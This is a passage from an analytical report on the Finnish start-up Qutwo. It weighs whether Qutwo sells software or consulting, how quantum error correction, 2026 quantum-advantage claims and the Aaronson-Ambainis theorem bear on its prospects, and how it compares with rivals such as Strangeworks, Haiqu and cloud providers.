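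But the Deployment Strategist would also record what Qutwo learns from each project and feed it back into Qutwo OS. Qutwo calls design partnerships "the entry point", not "the destination". Its job advert *Full-Stack & ML Systems Engineer* is for someone to turn research into reliable business software with a proper user interface. Qutwo wouldn't need this hire if it only wanted to sell advice. Preqin describes Qutwo as a provider of software as a service (software that customers rent over the internet), but this is weaker evidence because such databases often rely on companies' own descriptions.

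The number of engineers each new customer needs would be a better test. Suppose Metsä's project takes ten engineers, costing €1.2 million a year. If a second forest company needs only two because Qutwo can reuse the software, the cost falls to €240,000, and Qutwo can keep most of what that customer pays. If the second company also needs ten, Qutwo OS has saved Qutwo very little. So far, Qutwo's three named customers work in fashion, finance and forestry, which makes it harder to reuse software between projects.

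Qutwo's value depends heavily on whether its customers are buying software or consulting. As a rough assumption, buyers pay eight times yearly revenue for a good software company and one and a half times for a consultancy. To justify €325 million, Qutwo would then need yearly revenue of about €41 million as a software company or about €217 million as a consultancy. If a consultancy earns €200,000 per employee, €217 million would take nearly 1,100 people, more than three times as many as Silo AI had when AMD bought it.

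Silo AI is also a reason not to take such multiples too literally. It mostly sold its engineers' time, but AMD wanted the team. A chip maker or cloud company might one day want Qutwo's team just as much, regardless of how much Qutwo's customers are paying.

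## When could quantum computers matter to Qutwo, and who are its rivals?

Quantum computers are unlikely to improve Qutwo's work for Zalando, OP Pohjola or Metsä before the 2030s, and for some of that work they may never be worth using. Current machines make too many errors, and correcting the errors will make the machines slow. In the meantime, Qutwo competes with cloud providers and specialist companies that also want to connect businesses to quantum hardware.

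### Why errors limit quantum computers

Heat, stray electromagnetic fields and slightly wrong control signals can all change the state of a qubit. Operations on two qubits usually fail most often. IQM is aiming for a two-qubit fidelity of 99.7% in the first model of its Halocene series, meaning that about three in 1,000 of these operations would go wrong. A program with 1,000 of them would run without an error about 5% of the time. With 5,000, the chance falls to about one in three million.

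A 5% success rate can be good enough for a planning problem, because the customer can score every plan and keep the best one. A success rate of one in three million is too low to be useful, and the quantum programs with the best theoretical case usually need millions of operations or more.

The remedy is to spread information over several qubits. An ordinary computer could do something similar by storing three copies of a bit and taking the majority value. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. Qubits are harder to protect, since physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and reading a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. Engineers therefore entangle a group of physical qubits so that together they hold the state of one logical qubit. Extra qubits check whether neighbours in the group agree, without revealing the state. An ordinary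 computer then works out which errors probably occurred and how to undo them, and it has to keep up with new errors.

A bigger group of physical qubits can survive more errors. In the surface code, one of the best-known designs, a number called the distance, d, measures the level of protection. A group with distance 3 can recover from any single error, and one with distance 11 from any five. The standard layout needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits, which is 17 for distance 3 and 241 for distance 11. By a common rule of thumb, the chance of a logical error in each round of checks is about 0.1 × (100p)^((d+1)/2), where p is the error rate of the physical operations.

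| Physical error rate | Logical error rate, distance 3 | Logical error rate, distance 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (1 in 333) | 1 in 111 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 640 million |

The top row uses IQM's target for its first Halocene, and the bottom row uses the 99.95% fidelity that an IQM presentation listed as a requirement for error correction. At the higher error rate, the small group is less reliable than a single physical qubit because the operations that check for errors can themselves fail. Cutting physical errors by a factor of six makes the large group nearly 50,000 times more reliable, so the quality of the qubits matters at least as much as their number.

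### What will LUMI-IQ be able to do?

LUMI-IQ is a quantum computer that IQM will install in Kajaani, Finland, and connect to a publicly funded AI supercomputer. A Halocene H4 with 150 physical qubits will arrive in 2027, according to *LUMI AI Factory advances toward Europe's first superconducting quantum computer* (Jakobsson, 2026). Upgrades in 2028 should make its logical qubits more reliable, and a Halocene H5 will follow in 2029.

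LUMI-IQ will support calculations with at most nine logical qubits, according to IQM's press release, which appeared in The Quantum Insider's *IQM Plans Logical-Qubit System for Finland’s LUMI AI Factory*. That figure is for distance 3, the weakest protection in the table above. The machine will also be able to encode logical qubits with distance 11, but each takes up so many physical qubits that the machine will probably hold very few.

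A laptop can simulate nine perfect qubits instantly, since their state is only 512 numbers. Metsä's wood procurement could easily involve thousands of yes-or-no decisions, and many quantum optimisation methods need at least one qubit for each. Users could run LUMI-IQ without error correction to get many more qubits, but only for short programs. LUMI-IQ will be valuable for learning how to work with logical qubits, but Metsä is very unlikely to use it to plan felling in 2029.

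Manufacturers have more ambitious plans for other machines. IQM intends to release Halocene models with more than 1,000 qubits and to reach fault tolerance, meaning error correction good enough for long programs, by 2030. IBM's Starling, designed to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, is due in 2029 (IBM, 2025). The companies could miss these targets. If Qutwo's €25 million lasts for two to four years, as estimated earlier, it will run out between 2028 and 2030 unless customers bring in enough income. Qutwo therefore can't count on useful quantum hardware arriving in time to justify its next funding round.

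LUMI-IQ could help Qutwo in a smaller way, because companies will be able to use it for research and development. Qutwo could test its software there with a customer such as OP Pohjola. But LUMI also plans to offer consulting, training and a library of examples of adding quantum methods to existing AI work. LUMI AI Factory (2026) launched its first quantum services in October, with access to hybrid computing and expert support. A company that only wants to try quantum computing may get much of what it needs from these public services.

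### Quantum advantage in 2026

Several teams reported in 2026 that a quantum computer had done a task that ordinary computers could not do. None of the tasks was a business problem, and one of the most prominent claims held up for less than four months.

On 30 July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that an IBM machine had met the criteria for quantum advantage by running a partly random program and recording the strings of 0s and 1s that came out. The strings have no use in themselves, but the aim is to produce them with the right probabilities, which is hard on ordinary chips if the program is complicated enough.

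It is hard to prove that the quantum computer got the probabilities right in such tests. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) used a program made mainly of Clifford gates, operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. This let them measure how accurately the machine ran it. They made the program hard to simulate by adding T gates, which are not Clifford gates, only where they would not disturb the error checks. In the version their paper describes, 64 qubits ran the program and another 12 checked for errors. The machine produced 1,389 usable strings in about 14 minutes, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be perfect.

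IBM's machine detected errors without correcting them. The team threw away every run in which a check found a problem and kept only about one in 2,600. Longer programs would leave even fewer usable runs, so the method can't scale indefinitely. A company that rented the machine would also have to pay for the discarded runs.

Ordinary computers soon caught up. The version announced in July had its qubits in a line, which let other researchers simulate it with about 159 hours of GPU time. Martiel and colleagues switched to a ring to block that shortcut. In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, reproduced the ring version on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for IBM's machine, with a fidelity of at least 0.908. They also reproduced a related IBM experiment in 21 minutes, although its designers had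 estimated that some ordinary methods would take up to 10²⁵ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness to the error checks. The checks left few places for T gates early in the program, so only one of the 314 was in the first 50 of 73 layers. T gates near the end make the program only slightly harder to simulate. A better design might avoid this problem, and Martiel and colleagues had warned that faster simulations were likely. But the episode is a good reason to treat estimates of how long an ordinary computer would need as provisional. That includes the possible century of supercomputer time for the calculation Starr (2026) describes in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*.

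Simulating physics is closer to practical use. IBM (2026) and the software company Algorithmiq announced on the same day in July that they had simulated a quantum material that ordinary methods could not. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* also describes an experiment by Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit on quantum effects that leading classical simulations could not reproduce. Work like this might eventually help companies that develop batteries, drugs or catalysts, but banks and retailers don't usually need to simulate materials.

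Quantinuum's result is more secure in that no better algorithm can overturn it. Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality*, devised a game in which a referee secretly divides all strings of n bits into two equal halves. The player receives a quantum state that combines every string in one half, then earns a point for naming a string from the other half or loses a point for naming one from the same half.

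A player without a quantum computer can only read the state, which reveals a single string from the losing half. With three bits, there are eight strings, and four of them win. Ruling out the one that came up leaves seven, so the chance of guessing a winning string is four in seven, or 57%. With 37 bits, the chance is barely above 50%. A quantum computer can convert the state into a combination of all the winning strings before reading it, so it would win every round if it made no errors.

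Quantinuum's machine played with strings of up to 37 bits, which took 55 qubits. Errors lowered its score in the largest games, but it still did significantly better than any player without a quantum computer could. The referee and player shared the same machine, which Benedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a loophole. Swayne writes in *Game On* (2026), an account of the experiment, that larger games will probably need better hardware and error correction.

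The game is very different from anything OP Pohjola or Zalando does, because the player must start with a quantum state. *Provable and Verifiable Quantum Advantage in Sample Complexity* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains that the advantage disappears if the player gets ordinary samples instead. Payment records and shopping baskets are ordinary data, and the work of turning them into a suitable quantum state could easily cancel out any advantage.

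### When a quadratic speed-up is too small

Quantum computers usually offer a quadratic speed-up at best on search and optimisation problems. If an ordinary method needs a million steps, the quantum version needs about a thousand. The saving grows with the size of the problem, but each quantum step takes much longer, especially with error correction.

*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2021), by Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google, shows when a quantum computer's saving in steps would outweigh the extra time each step takes. Suppose the quantum method needs M steps that each take a time q, and the ordinary method needs M² steps that each take a time c. Both finish in the same time, q²/c, when M = q/c. The ordinary computer solves any smaller problem faster.

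One example is a quantum version of simulated annealing, a method modeled on the cooling of metal. Each step would take about 440 milliseconds on an error-corrected quantum computer, compared with seven nanoseconds on one ordinary processor core. The quantum computer would break even after about 63 million steps, or 320 days. An ordinary computer can also divide the work among many cores, which would delay break-even much further. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way.

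| Type of speed-up | Break-even against one core | Break-even against 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years |
| Quadratic, with quantum steps ten times faster | 3.2 days | 8.8 years |
| Quartic (M steps instead of M⁴) | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |

Babbush and colleagues concluded that quadratic speed-ups would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage, even if their logical operations became more than ten times faster. They considered quartic speed-ups much more promising, but nobody has found one for most business planning problems.

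The break-even time depends on the square of the time per quantum step, so slow hardware is a serious handicap. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) reports that Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine took 80 milliseconds for each layer of two-qubit operations in one experiment, because it had to move the ions. Google's superconducting chips took 20 nanoseconds. Neither figure includes error correction. Trapped ions do have strengths, including low error rates and the ability to link any two qubits.

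This is bad news for the risk analysis that OP Pohjola is studying. The known quantum method for it has a quadratic speed-up, and an ordinary computer can run the thousands of simulated futures in parallel on separate cores. A bank that needs its results by the next morning can't use a method that catches up with an ordinary computer only after running for several years. More qubits alone won't be enough to change this, but better quantum algorithms or much faster error correction could, so a research programme may still be sensible.

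The same goes for planning problems. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, would need about 840 million steps to search the combinations of 60 yes-or-no decisions. At 10 milliseconds a step, that would take just over three months, compared with the 36 years calculated earlier for an ordinary computer that checks every combination. But a quantum method has to beat good conventional solvers, which often handle problems of this size in seconds.

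### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

In November 2026, a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture ruled out one kind of much larger speed-up. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had published the conjecture in 2009. The start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an unreleased Anthropic model on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026).

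In the theorem's setting, a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a long row of closed boxes, each containing a random 0 or 1, while opening as few as possible. A quantum computer can examine a combination of many boxes in a single look. According to the theorem, on most such rows, an ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes without exponentially more looks.

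The proof shows that at least one box noticeably influences the quantum computer's answer, unless that answer is nearly the same whatever the boxes contain. An ordinary computer can open that box, then find and open the next most influential one, and continue until the remaining boxes hardly affect the answer. The number of boxes it opens grows only as a fixed power of the number of quantum looks, but the difference can still be large. If the power were six, for example, 100 quantum looks could correspond to a trillion ordinary ones.

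The theorem limits the hope that a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about patternless data exponentially faster than a classical computer. Most experts did not expect such speed-ups anyway, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The theorem does not affect simulating physics and chemistry. It also does not affect factoring large numbers, because the quantum method relies on a repeating pattern. Exponential speed-ups also remain possible on random data for some problems that involve finding a solution rather than answering yes or no.

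The theorem also covers only how often a computer reads its data, not how long the whole calculation takes. It does not rule out quadratic speed-ups or cases where a quantum computer reads the same data but processes it faster.

It changes little for Qutwo's customers. Deciding whether a payment is fraudulent is a yes-or-no question, but payments are full of patterns, so the theorem does not directly apply. But ordinary machine learning already exploits many of those patterns, and nobody has shown that a quantum computer would do much better. Qutwo will have to look for customer problems with the right kind of structure, and it may find very few in retail or forestry.

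### Who are Qutwo's rivals?

The Next Web names Amazon Braket, Azure Quantum, Google Quantum AI, Classiq, Strangeworks and Q-CTRL as competitors, but they do different things. Amazon Braket and Microsoft's Azure Quantum rent out time on several manufacturers' quantum computers. Classiq makes software that designs quantum circuits from a description of what they should do. Q-CTRL makes software that reduces errors, partly by adjusting the signals that control the qubits. Strangeworks is closest to Qutwo's idea, since its customers can already send optimisation problems to ordinary solvers or quantum machines through one platform.

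Haiqu also calls its product an operating system. It includes AI agents that help researchers choose and design quantum experiments, tools for developers, and a program that manages the runs. In its launch announcement, published by The Quantum Insider as *Haiqu Launches Agentic Quantum Operating System For Enterprise Applications R&D*, the company reported cutting the cost of a molecular simulation from $30,000 to about $25 and its running time from more than nine hours to 30 seconds. Haiqu ran the test itself, comparing two ways of using a quantum computer. An ordinary computer might have done the same simulation for less. The consultancies Capgemini and Deloitte had early access, and both could use such software to compete with Qutwo for advisory work.

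Algorithmiq develops quantum algorithms for chemistry, materials and the life sciences, and sells noise-reduction software through IBM's catalogue. It was headquartered in Finland, but announced a move to Milan five days after The Next Web reported on Qutwo's round. It won a $2 million prize for simulating medical treatments using ordinary and quantum computing together (Algorithmiq, 2026). It has published more evidence of quantum expertise than Qutwo, but it concentrates on scientific problems and doesn't offer shopping agents or delivery plans.

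| Rival | What it mainly offers | What it controls | Overlap with Qutwo now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Braket | Rented quantum computers and simulators | Data centres, billing and often the customer's data | Access to hardware |
| Azure Quantum | Rented quantum computers and programming tools | The same, plus Microsoft's office and AI software | Access to hardware, AI agents |
| Classiq | Automatic circuit design | Its programming tools | Small |
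| Strangeworks | One platform for many solvers and machines | The platform, but not most of the solvers | Large |
| Q-CTRL | Error reduction and hardware control | Software close to the qubits | Small |
| Haiqu | Agents and tools for quantum experiments | Its tools and the program that manages runs | Moderate |
| Algorithmiq | Algorithms for science, noise reduction | Its algorithms | Small |

Some of these companies could become suppliers to Qutwo. Qutwo OS could send a task to a machine on Amazon Braket and use Q-CTRL's software to reduce errors. Qutwo would then have less to build, but it would have to share the customer's payment and might depend on a company that could later copy its product.

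### Will cloud providers absorb the orchestration layer?

The best argument for an independent orchestration layer is that cloud providers have a financial interest in where customers run their computations. Amazon earns more when a customer buys more of its computing time. An independent supplier can recommend a machine from one of Amazon's rivals or a conventional solver on the customer's own server. Large companies also tend to use more than one cloud, and a bank may want to keep some of its data on its own premises.

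Uncertainty about hardware also helps Qutwo. Superconducting circuits, trapped ions and individual atoms all have serious backers, and the best choice may change several times. A customer that writes its software for one machine might have to rewrite much of it for the next. Qutwo can save the customer that work if it can describe the problem once and translate it for each machine. Snowflake is an encouraging example from data software. It became a large company by selling a database that runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds, although all three sell their own.

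Qutwo isn't perfectly neutral either. Sarlin's family office has invested in the quantum companies QMill and SemiQon, and Tan co-founded IQM. These ties don't mean Qutwo would favour those companies' products, but a careful customer would ask how its software chooses.

Cloud providers also have a powerful advantage, because they can offer the routing for free. They charge for computing time, so a free tool that leads customers to use more of it pays for itself. They also already have contracts with most large companies, whereas Qutwo has to pass a security review with each new customer. Manufacturers are adding their own software, which may hide many of the differences between machines that Qutwo proposes to manage.

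Something similar happened with containers, which package software so that it runs on any server. Docker made them popular, but Kubernetes, a free program from Google, became the standard tool for orchestration, which means deciding which container runs where. The big cloud providers then sold Kubernetes as a service and earned far more from orchestration than Docker did. In 2019 Docker sold the part of its business that served large companies, and it survived by concentrating on tools for developers.

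Routing will probably become a cheap or free feature. It is a fairly small part of the work, and a cloud provider can test several solvers on a problem just as Qutwo can. A detailed model of how Metsä buys wood is much harder for Amazon to copy, because it depends on months of work with Metsä's planners. Qutwo is more likely to keep customers with such models than with the software that picks a machine, although it will also need to reuse parts of the models elsewhere.

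### What if useful hardware comes late?

Qutwo can sell most of its current services without a working quantum computer, because its projects for all three named customers can run on ordinary chips. The Next Web expects Qutwo to remain a useful business if quantum hardware takes longer than planned, but a smaller one than its valuation implies.

Qutwo would find it harder to sell studies of future quantum needs. A bank might pay for one in 2026 because it fears falling behind, but would be less likely to pay for another in 2029 if nothing had changed. Large research partnerships would be at risk for the same reason, especially after a new chief executive arrived or profits fell. Some of Qutwo's quantum scientists might also leave for companies that build the machines.

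A long delay in quantum computing would hurt several of Qutwo's rivals more than Qutwo itself. Classiq and Haiqu depend on companies wanting to run quantum programs, while Qutwo can have its staff work on ordinary AI and optimisation. But those markets have strong competitors, from Gurobi to the big consultancies and AI developers, and a customer there has no particular reason to choose a company that specialises in quantum computing.

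An early breakthrough would not necessarily help Qutwo either. If a manufacturer built a machine that clearly beat every other method at an important business task, customers could rent it directly and would have little need for software to choose between machines. Qutwo would benefit most from a period in which different kinds of quantum computer are best at different tasks. Sarlin's forecast that ordinary and quantum machines will work side by side for years roughly fits this, but the hardware planned for 2029 will probably be a step towards that period rather than its start.
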